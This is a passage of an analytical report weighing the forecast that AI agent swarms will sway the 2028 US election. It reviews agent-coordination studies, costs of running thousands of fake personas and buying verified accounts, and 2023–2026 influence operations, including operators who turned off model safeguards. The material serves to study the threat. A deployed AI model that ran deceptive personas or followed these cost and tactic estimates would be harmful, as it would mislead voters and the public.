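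### Scoring a 90% forecast

A Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The forecaster writes the probability as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the square of the gap, so lower is better:

Score = (forecast − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives deployment a 90% chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the test returns a "yes" and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it returns a "no". A forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Within the "very likely" band, the penalty for a "no" ranges from 0.64 at 80% to about 0.90 at 95%.

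Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for weather forecasts and added the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "no rain". His version runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.02 and 1.62 for the same two cases. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, uses the squared gap for only one outcome, which is now common for yes-or-no questions.

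Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose Anna believes deployment has a 70% chance but says 90% to sound bold. Given her belief, she should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Saying 70% would lower that to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, and a lower score is better. Kolassa notes that scoring the unsquared gap would reward forecasters for saying 0% or 100%.

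One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, however. Even when 90% forecasts are perfectly judged, about one in ten will fail. Forecasters normally average their scores over many questions and compare them with a simple baseline. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the two-outcome version, while giving a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. There is no comparable rate for swarms in presidential elections, so a score for 2028 could show how one claim turned out but not whether Kunst is good at forecasting.

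### Public forecasting questions

There appears to be no public forecasting question about AI swarms and the 2028 election. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, traders put the chance that AI will be a bigger political issue than China by the end of 2028 at 67%. That question is about AI as a political issue, not its use to deceive voters, so the 67% isn't an estimate for any of the three claims.

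Another question on the site is closer to the subject and shows how much the criteria matter. Manifold's *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election* covers any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and stood at 82%. Its deadline is 1 January 2028, ten months before Americans vote. A vote swing of 5% to 10% could resolve it as yes, but so could a significant rise in polarisation or a policy change that followed from AI recommendations. The person who wrote the question also judges the answer and planned to hold a small stake in it.

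The best example to follow is an older, narrower question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate that a large language model…*, which asked whether the reports would say that such a model may have been used in an influence operation. The question specified which documents would decide it and when they would be read. The crowd's final forecast was 16% and the answer was no, giving a Brier score of about 0.03. That answer reflects only what Meta reported, and people may have used language models this way on its platforms without Meta noticing or disclosing it.

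Forecasters were less sceptical about the following year. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) concerned attempts to influence the 2024 presidential election, and its 64 forecasters settled on a probability of 66%. A "yes" would again depend on a statement by Meta, and AI-driven accounts that merely posted on a schedule might be enough.

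## Checking whether the technology can do what the forecast needs

The forecast can come true only if someone is able to build a swarm by 2028. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who didn't sign the *Science* article, told the Guardian that the threat was technically feasible. In the same report, Schroeder said that small bot armies are easy to build.

A small bot army may still fall well short of a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that they think matter for influence operations: coordination without constant central command, the ability to map and enter communities, human-like variety, self-improvement from feedback, and continuous presence. There is much better evidence for the first than for the other four.

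### Coordination without constant command

An operator with thousands of personas can't direct each one by hand, so the agents have to divide the work and keep their messages consistent on their own. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to adapt locally and synchronise with a central program from time to time.

They cite an experiment on how such groups behave, which their co-author Baronchelli helped to run. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group had settled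 on one letter by about round 15. The least advanced model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

After a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers tried to overturn that choice by adding agents that always picked the other letter. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, one such agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough in one case. With the older Llama 2, it could take 67%. Similar experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

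The agents reached agreement without a leader, but the game rewarded them for matching, and agreeing on a letter is much simpler than running a campaign. The tipping points could also cause trouble for an operator, because a swarm that one stray agent can redirect may not stick to its task. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that groups of agents might abandon the constraints their designers set.

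Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, came closer to a real campaign. The team, most of whom work at the University of Southern California, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten of them promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The team ran three versions, three times each:

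- The campaigners knew only their goal.
- They also knew which accounts were their teammates.
- They also reviewed their results every five steps, and a coordinating agent turned their suggestions into a ranked list of strategies.

In the first version, 82% of the campaigners' reposts were of one another's posts. The share rose to 96% in the second, where they knew their teammates, and was 94% in the third, where they also planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents need little more than a list of allies to coordinate. But according to their appendix, the second version's prompt also added "explicit instructions for coordination", so the agents may have coordinated because they were told to. Agents that coordinate only when told to would still be good enough for an operator.

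*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, used far more agents. In one run, 1,000 campaign agents targeted 10,000 simulated civilians, and a manager program gave the campaign agents private guidance. Another run had 10,000 campaign agents and 100,000 civilians. The software took each campaign through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, using an open model with 31 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards. Schroeder, Kunst and Cha are among the paper's seven authors.

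Agents have also communicated with one another outside such simulations. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had done so. Difficulty coordinating large numbers of agents is therefore unlikely to limit a swarm in 2028.

### Mapping and entering communities

It is less clear that agents can win an audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024) as evidence that they can, but in that paper Truong, Lou and colleagues studied what happens once fake accounts have followers.

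Truong and colleagues built their model on a real network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. The simulated posts contain no text, only one number for quality and another for appeal. Users are more likely to repost posts that are appealing, recent and popular with the accounts they follow. The researchers added fake accounts that posted only worthless material, then measured the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds.

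| Tactic | Setting | Quality compared with a network without fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | Each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | Fake accounts' posts get 32 times the exposure of real ones; 1% chance of following | Less than 70% |
| Deception | Every fake post has the maximum appeal; 1% chance of following | About 70% |
| All three | The highest setting of each | 30% |

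Infiltration did the most damage in the model, but the researchers set its level at 10%, which gives each fake account about 1,000 followers in a network of 10,000 people. The model supports the claim that infiltration would be harmful if it worked, but it can't show whether an AI agent could attract that many followers, or any.

In the same study, fake accounts did less harm when they targeted influential or vulnerable users than when they gained followers at random. An operator might still want a map of a network to find communities, and follower counts are public. But Menczer, who co-wrote both this study and the *Science* article, says that researchers have lost the platform data they need to monitor manipulation, and outside operators may face some of the same restrictions.

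In an essay republished by Stuff, a technology site, Menczer argues that agents could win followers by talking about the latest game with a sports fan and current events with someone who follows the news. He believes that current AI already lets malicious organisations deploy large numbers of autonomous, coordinated agents on several platforms. His opinion is well informed, and he can point to a 2023 network of crypto-scam bots that gained many followers using much weaker models. His argument would be more convincing if he had measured how many members of a local parents' group, for example, come to follow or trust an AI persona.

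### Human-like variety

A language model can easily write in two different voices, but a swarm needs thousands, and its accounts must also vary in posting times and profile pictures. The research that Schroeder and colleagues cite on this point shows that detectors look for suspiciously similar accounts, but it doesn't show that agents can avoid looking alike.

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues provides evidence to the contrary. They used software that converts each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. A score of 1 is the highest similarity the method can measure. The ordinary users' posts scored about 0.62 on average. The campaigners' posts scored 0.89 when they knew only their goal, 0.90 when they knew their teammates and 0.91 when they planned together, so better coordination made the posts slightly more alike.

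All 50 agents ran on the same language model, so the model alone can't explain the gap. The shared goal and hashtag probably account for much of it. Nobody told the campaigners to sound different from one another, and an operator who cared about detection presumably would, so the experiment doesn't show that varied messages are impossible. It suggests that agents working towards one goal become more alike unless something stops them, and the voting version included advice to adopt shared key phrases.

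### Self-improvement from feedback

Schroeder and colleagues suggest, without citing a study, that swarms may run "millions of micro-A/B tests". In an A/B test, a sender shows two versions of a message to similar audiences and keeps the one that does better.

In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents that reviewed their results did slightly better. Ordinary users reposted their posts 1.19 times on average, compared with 1.02 when the agents only knew who their teammates were and 0.75 when they knew only their goal. Comments stayed at about one for every three posts, and the audience didn't become more diverse. The agents settled on basic marketing strategies, such as promoting successful posts and keeping the message consistent.

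Olejnik and colleagues' campaigns included an adaptation phase, in which the manager could assess progress and revise its guidance. Most of the change in simulated opinion came before this phase, when the agents were producing and amplifying content. The researchers didn't compare campaigns with and without the phase, so their results don't show how much it helped.

A swarm would also need a very large audience to learn from millions of tests. Suppose 1% of viewers reply to one version of a post and 1.2% reply to another. By the usual statistical standard, an operator would need about 43,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A million such tests would take roughly 85 billion views. Bigger differences are easier to detect, and telling 1% from 2% takes only about 2,300 views of each version. A swarm could therefore learn quickly which jokes get a poor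 response, but fine-tuning every message for every small community would be much harder.

### Continuous presence

Software can easily post around the clock, but keeping a persona believable for months also requires a record of what the persona has said and an account that the platform doesn't remove.

Giving an AI persona a memory of its past posts has become much cheaper. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that this Chinese model can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A persona that posts 20 times a day, at 60 tokens a post, would write about 438,000 tokens in a year, so the model could read all of them before writing the next post, though it might still get some details wrong.

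There is less evidence about long-running swarms. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues lasted 50 steps, and the agents in the naming game remembered only five turns. Schroeder and colleagues expect personas to stay in communities for long periods and gradually change their language and identity. This is the most speculative of the five advances, since testing it would require an experiment lasting months among real people.

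### What a simulation can't show

Real platforms have far more people per fake account than these simulations do. Campaigners made up a fifth of all accounts in the simulations by Orlando and colleagues and one in eleven in those by Olejnik and colleagues. On a platform with 100 million users, 5,000 personas would make up one in 20,000 accounts. Orlando and colleagues also drew half of each user's recommended posts at random from accounts the user didn't follow. This let campaigners reach strangers, which might be hard to do with a new account on a real platform.

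The simulated people are a bigger problem. In the largest study, trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points further on a 0-to-10 scale than in matching runs without campaigners. But the researchers had decided in advance how a post could change an opinion. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a formula combined that judgement with factors such as trust in the source and repetition, so a different formula would have produced a different shift. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion, and they leave platform moderation to future work.

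Orlando and colleagues list limits of their study, including that it used one language model and one hashtag and ran each version only three times. The ten campaigners also had few possible links between them, so most of those links could form quickly, which could hide differences between the more coordinated versions.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may still be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, because defenders can't see inside an attacker's system. That is a good reason to run simulations. They can show that the software works and that one tactic does more than another under the same assumptions, but not how many real accounts would survive or how many real people would follow them.

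### The cost of writing 100,000 posts a day

Suppose an operator runs 5,000 personas that each post 20 times a day, for a total of 100,000 posts a day. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a reasonable model to price because it has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Franzen gave the developer's off-peak prices as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million tokens written, and double that at peak times. DeepSeek (2026) attributes its lower prices to a more efficient design that uses only a small part of the model at a time.

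The cost depends mainly on how much the model reads before each post. The two cases below are assumptions made for this estimate.

| Case | Tokens per post | Cost per day, off-peak | Cost per day, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use: a short profile and the discussion | 2,000 read, 100 written | $36 | $72 |
| Heavy use: long histories, planning and drafts | 20,000 read, 1,000 written | $360 | $720 |

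In the light case, the model reads 200 million tokens for $30 and writes 10 million for $6. The heavy case uses ten times as many tokens and costs ten times as much. Rereading material that the model has recently processed can cost as little as $0.003 per million tokens, so a system that reused the same profiles could cost less.

Prices also change. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) shows the same $0.15 and $0.60 on 26 November at OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Two days earlier, the prices there were $0.03 and $0.20. An operator who ran the model privately would pay for hardware instead, but the developer couldn't cut off the operator's access.

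For comparison, a 2022 study found that 200 fake comments cost about ten euros, or roughly five cents each. At that rate, 100,000 comments a day would cost about $5,000. That price included the accounts that posted the comments, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives some idea of how small a share of the total cost now goes to writing.

### The cost of 5,000 accounts

Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone number, and sellers charge a fee to receive that code for someone else. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, also signed the swarm article.

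According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying an account cost an average of $0.10 on X and Instagram worldwide and $0.08 on Meta. For accounts registered in the United States, the average across platforms was $0.26. At those rates, 5,000 accounts would cost $500 on X, or $1,300 at the US average, about the same as 36 days of text in the light off-peak case. On WhatsApp, at $1.02 each, they would cost $5,100.

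When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, an operator who had to pay for failed attempts would spend about $6,200 instead of $1,300. But accounts can cost less than the listed price if several share a SIM card. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older prices for Google accounts, when a SIM card cost $0.14 to $0.42, so five accounts sharing one card would cost about 3 to 8 cents each.

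The Cambridge prices cover the year to July 2025 and may have changed since. *SecuritySnack* (2026), from the security company DomainTools, reported in August that the market for resold accounts was still growing, but growth doesn't show whether prices have risen or fallen.

An approaching election might not make accounts more expensive either. The Cambridge team looked at prices in the month before 61 national elections and found no link between the elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about an election in another. But prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from.

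These prices are for new, empty accounts. The bus driver who has posted about fishing for eight months also needs a posting history. Operators can buy accounts that are years old and have believable histories, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) points out, but a quiet hobbyist's account that suddenly posts only about politics may attract attention. Building a history that fits the persona takes time, and an operator who wanted every persona to have two years of posts by election day would have had to start in November 2026.

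Generating text for 5,000 personas from early December 2026 to 7 November 2028 would cost about $25,000 in the light off-peak case and $500,000 in the heavy peak case. Staff, equipment and replacement accounts would add to that. If platforms removed half the accounts every week, replacing them would cost about $650 a week at the average US price, but the new accounts would have no history or followers. A government, a political party or a large consultancy could afford all of this, so cost is unlikely to prevent a swarm in 2028.

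## Checking whether anyone is already using AI swarms

Several groups have already used AI agents to run fake accounts, but none of the best-known operations clearly has all five properties in the *Science* definition. The closest are campaigns that American officials and security researchers described to the New York Times in September 2026. Much of the evidence about those campaigns comes from anonymous sources.

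### Five earlier cases

The earliest case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency websites with posts that ChatGPT apparently wrote. They had names, photographs and biographies, and they replied to and reposted one another. Yang and Menczer found them because some had posted the chatbot's refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model". Anyone checking the posts would have deleted the refusals, so the network probably ran with little supervision. But there is no sign that the accounts remembered earlier conversations or changed tactics when readers responded.

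In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm with 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans. According to the department, a senior editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, organised work on the software behind the accounts, and an officer of Russia's FSB security service was also involved. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described the software, called Meliorator, in an advisory published the same day. It stored each invented person as a "soul" and each automated action, such as liking or reposting, as a "thought". The accounts had more convincing identities than those in an ordinary botnet, but their actions followed scenarios prepared in advance, and the software worked only on X at the time.

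In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote about leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. They described a system that profiles individuals and produces tailored messages for realistic personas, and they linked it to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company had also gathered profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to be able to do, but weaker evidence of how the system performed, because they are the company's own description of it.

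Doublespeed, an American start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, openly sells a similar service for marketing. It runs AI-generated influencers from racks of smartphones, so that each account appears to belong to someone with their own phone. Running accounts for a political client would take much the same equipment. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into the company's systems, which controlled about 1,100 phones and more than 400 TikTok accounts. Many of the accounts were advertising products without disclosing it.

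Puma Shen, a Taiwanese member of parliament who campaigns against Chinese disinformation, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI bots had become more active on Threads and Facebook over the previous two or three months. He said they buried political discussions in information that nobody could check, and told younger people not to take sides between Taiwan and China if they didn't know enough. Shen worried that this would make people like him look radical, which is close to what the *Science* paper calls synthetic consensus. But this is one politician's observation, and nobody can tell from fluent replies alone whether an agent posted them by itself or a person pasted them in from a chatbot.

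### The September 2026 report on AI agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report of 18 September, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. The operators downloaded open Chinese AI models and used them to build agents. In most cases, they turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. With very little human involvement, hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated the messages.

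The officials considered it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. They spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to speak publicly about it. A reprint of the report, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that investigators traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. It also cites Brookings Institution researcher Kyle Chan, who said open models, which no company can shut down, allow a new level of autonomy.

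Some campaigns are described in much more detail than others, and the Chinese one is the hardest to assess. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times report, notes that details about it were more limited and that officials said it had experimented with the same basic approach. The summary gives no figure for the campaign's size or reach and names no target.

### The Iranian accounts aimed at Americans

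Officials and researchers found the Iranian campaign especially worrying. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

Meta had removed a very similar network three weeks before the Times report. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), it consisted of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to people in Iran, some posing as everyday Americans. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* says the Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers and describes the personas as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The target,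 politics, cities and follower count match those in the Times report, so this is probably the same network.

If it is, the campaign that worried officials most had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, though it may have had others on X or TikTok. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand. But the Instagram accounts averaged more than 2,500 followers each, although some of those followers may have been bots or people outside the United States.

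Meta also described a smaller role for AI. Axios reported that the operators used it to create some of the content, including memes, which is much less than running every stage of a campaign. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or didn't publish. The "hundreds" of agents and the full automation may also apply to the campaigns as a group rather than to each one. The Iranian network is good evidence that a hostile state used AI personas against American audiences in 2026, but only the anonymous sources support the claim that agents ran it.

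### IntelEye's thousand working accounts

The evidence of automation is better for one of the Israeli campaigns because the company behind it, IntelEye, admitted to it. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware company blacklisted by the United States, founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to discussions of Israel's national election, due in October 2026, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

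The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026) relayed a somewhat different account from Maor Sellek, a co-founder. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents using a DeepSeek model, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and weren't very successful. Sellek described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns but conceded that it should have told the platforms about the project. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

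Posting on both sides of an election fits Sellek's explanation, since someone trying to help or hurt Netanyahu would normally choose one side, but it would also fit a company testing a product before selling it. Sellek had a reason to play down the campaign's success, because a failed experiment sounds less harmful than a working one. The motive matters little for judging feasibility, because a private company founded three years earlier had agents operate about 1,000 working accounts during a real election campaign.

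The people who spoke to the Times called the campaigns "crude", and these details suggest why. Nine in ten of IntelEye's accounts were useless, and the rest attracted little interest. The Iranian personas relied on memes and tagging well-known people. Both campaigns look more like an old botnet with better software than a patient attempt to win the trust of a local parents' group. The method could still improve quickly. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can be fairly sophisticated and "blend in and look more like a human user".

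### How "minimal" became "fully autonomous"

The Times headline calls the campaigns "autonomous", but the report itself says they ran "with minimal human interaction". Edelson (2026) went further in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* (roughly, "Especially disturbing and dangerous"), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, claiming that the campaigns were fully autonomous and no longer needed a human operator. The article's next sentence, however, says the bots worked almost without human involvement. The Jerusalem Post's summary described hundreds of agents as "thousands of autonomous bots", apparently by counting accounts instead of the agents that ran them.

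The *Science* definition requires only minimal oversight, so the distinction between minimal and no oversight isn't important there. The distinction matters more when people cite the Times report as proof that machines now run propaganda by themselves.

The Times and the Jerusalem Post also left words out of a sentence from Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Both quoted the company as saying that automated systems can now produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". The original sentence ends with "per unit of output", and Meta wrote only that recent developments "suggest" this change. The missing words change the meaning, because the human effort per comment can be tiny even when people are running the campaign. This would be true if, for example, three employees planned a campaign all day and their software wrote 50,000 comments.

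### What Meta found in August 2026

Meta's report contains a more detailed example of such a mixture. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli network that it judged to be working for several paying clients. The operators created brands that looked like local news sources, religious organisations or activist groups. Automated accounts then used AI to write comments that suited each post, which made the brands look popular and made the platform's software more likely to show them to other people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

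The network targeted eight countries, including France before its 2026 municipal elections. It also used a small group of its bots in the New York mayoral campaign, where they posted in local Facebook groups and left comments. AI-run commenters have therefore already appeared in a local American election. Meta classed the automated accounts as less sophisticated, and they mostly promoted the brands. People apparently still chose the countries, clients and messages.

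Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some way that Meta could identify, even if only for profile photographs. A Russian network behind a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute had the most elaborate personas, with AI-generated faces, matching videos, biographies and research articles. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising, but only about 200 accounts followed its Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

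### The false-front operations of October 2026

Some of the most successful recent operations used AI mainly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes two campaigns that hid behind a think tank and invented journalists.

The think tank, the Social Research Center, appeared to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. Russian operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, while its local employees apparently did real research without knowing who employed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to make campaign material. But they also used it to produce fake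 leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

The Iranian campaign published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake journalists in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, so articles that persuaded a human editor could reach a large audience. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These comments were the part of the campaign most like a swarm, and they drew few likes, views or replies.

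OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the second-highest level of spread on Nimmo's scale, and had never disrupted one at that level before. Overall, though, it judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Neither was close to being a swarm, because people ran the main parts of both.

### Scoring the operations

In the table, "claimed" means the evidence comes only from leaked documents, unnamed officials or one person's account. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence of the property, so the operation might still have had it.

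| Operation | Lasting identities and memory | Coordinated, varied content | Real-time adaptation | Little human oversight | Several platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Not shown | Probably | Not shown |
| Russian bot farm on X, July 2024 | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Partly | No |
| GoLaxy, documents reported August 2025 | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Not shown | Not shown |
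| Doublespeed, December 2025 | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Bots in Taiwan, January 2026 | Not shown | Claimed | Not shown | Claimed | Claimed |
| Israeli network for hire, August 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Iranian accounts aimed at the US, August–September 2026 | Partly | Claimed | Not shown | Claimed | Yes |
| Chinese campaign, September 2026 | Not shown | Claimed | Not shown | Claimed | Claimed |
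| IntelEye, September 2026 | Not shown | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| False-front operations, October 2026 | Yes | Partly | Not shown | No | Yes |

The evidence is weakest for real-time adaptation. The Israeli agents tailored comments to particular posts, which is a limited form of it. A swarm would also switch arguments when one was failing with a group. To prove that this had happened, investigators would need a record of what the agents posted, how people reacted and what the agents did next. Platforms and operators may have such records, but outsiders usually see only the posts.

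It is almost as hard to establish that an account has memory. A fixed name, face and home town show that its identity lasts, but an account can keep all three for a year even if the software running it retains nothing from earlier conversations. The false-front operations score well on identity because people maintained their accounts' identities.

### Which version of the forecast these cases support

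None of these operations can make the 2028 forecast true, because they took place before the test period and were not about that election. But they show how a similar operation would score if it targeted the presidential race.

IntelEye's operation would come closest to passing the deployment test. It had far more than the required 20 accounts, and two organisations with internal records, the company and Meta, have confirmed that it existed. Evidence is missing on whether the accounts had lasting identities and adapted, and on the share of posts that people wrote, edited or approved over seven days. If the company's records filled those gaps and Meta or another independent body confirmed them, the operation would pass. It would fail the scale test on Sellek's figure of 1,000 accounts but might pass on the US official's figure of "thousands", so the result could depend on whether investigators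 count the accounts that somebody bought or the accounts that worked.

The Iranian network would probably fail the deployment test on the public evidence, because Meta has described AI-made content but not AI control. For the Israeli network for hire to pass, there would need to be proof that the bots themselves ran without much direction, not just that they wrote individual comments that way. Each network had fewer than 2,000 accounts on Meta's platforms. For the effect claim, follower counts can't show that any of these operations changed opinions or votes.

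WIRED's paraphrase of Kunst is easier to satisfy than these tests. A reader who accepts the Times report and a loose definition of a swarm could say the equivalent has already happened in Israel. That makes the deployment claim more plausible than it was in January 2026, when there was much less evidence that anyone had agents running hundreds of political accounts. It gives less support to the Guardian's phrase "at scale".

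### Whether the October 2026 paper disagrees

Schroeder and Kunst were still cautious after the Times report. In an October paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues found "currently no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They described such swarms as mainly experimental and expected people and AI to run campaigns together first.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Times, because the two used different thresholds. The paper's statement has three conditions: clear evidence, a fully autonomous swarm and a large operation. The Times described minimal human involvement instead of none, hundreds of agents instead of thousands, and campaigns that its own sources considered crude. The Times's account could be accurate without meeting any of the paper's conditions.

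The IntelEye campaign probably belongs between the second level of the paper's four-level ladder, where people direct coordinated personas, and the third, where agents adapt their messages with less supervision. The Iranian network may belong at the first or second level if Meta's description is complete. Nothing in either case suggests the fourth level, where agents revise their own goals.

Schroeder and colleagues also wrote that the use of small open models in coordinated real-world campaigns "remains untested", which is harder to reconcile with the Times report. This isn't a direct conflict either, because they were discussing models that run on ordinary computers, and the models in the Times campaigns may have been much larger. But if the Times sources were right, operators had already tried open models in real campaigns before the paper came out.

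The paper also gives a reason to expect partial swarms to last. People supply local knowledge, access to established accounts and political judgement, while AI writes posts in large numbers, translates them and produces many versions of a message. Operators who get good results this way may see no reason to remove the people. Such a campaign could be effective in 2028 and still fail a test that limits human editing to 5% of posts.

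### Trauthig's objection and the "first AI election"

Inga Trauthig, a propaganda researcher who didn't sign the *Science* article, doubts that operators will adopt swarms as soon as they can. She points out that the tools for AI propaganda already existed in 2024, but most propagandists kept to older methods. Her objection is about what operators choose to do, so evidence that agents can coordinate or that text costs little to generate doesn't refute it.

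The 2024 record mostly supports her. After that year's major elections, Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated, though many commentators had expected the US presidential race to be the "first AI election". Foreign operators did use AI. In May 2024, Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used OpenAI's tools for tasks such as writing social media comments in several languages. GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election* reported that US intelligence officials said before the vote that Russia had used AI to boost Donald Trump and denigrate Kamala Harris, and that Iran had used it to write fake posts and news articles.

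The phrase "first AI election" implied both that propagandists would use AI and that AI would shape the campaign. Propagandists did use it, but there is little sign that it shaped the campaign. Similarly, the 2028 forecast could be right that swarms will be used, but many people could remember it as a failed prediction that swarms would affect the election. The forecast could also be wrong about their use, because operators who were content to use AI as a writing aid in 2024 may still be content with that in 2028.

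The 2026 cases answer part of Trauthig's objection. It is no longer true that most propagandists ignore generative AI. Meta called it a near-standard part of their methods, a clear change from a year earlier. Meta's sample includes only networks it caught, and OpenAI's reports cover people who used OpenAI's products, so neither shows how many operations use no AI. But Meta looks for deceptive behaviour rather than AI, so its search method is less likely to explain its finding.

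However, using AI for profile photographs or internal reports is a much smaller step than giving agents control of a campaign, and Trauthig's point still applies to the larger step. The organisations with the most experience haven't rushed to hand their work to agents. DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists had used Anthropic's Claude as an assistant, to help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral and write down the principles behind their influence work. Doppelganger, which Meta considers Russia's most persistent covert campaign, still relied on large volumes of low-quality advertisements in 2026 and put little effort into personas, although related groups were trying other methods.

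Operators also have cheaper ways to find an audience. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, that used fake profiles, 24 Pages and about $21,400 of advertising to reach French and African audiences. The network ran patriotic advertisements to attract followers, then added political posts to their feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages, or roughly 12 cents of advertising per follower. The network also used AI in some form, but it relied heavily on advertising and human planning. Operators who can use these methods may wait to see a swarm win followers more cheaply before they rely on one.

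## Reading the 2026 midterms as an early test

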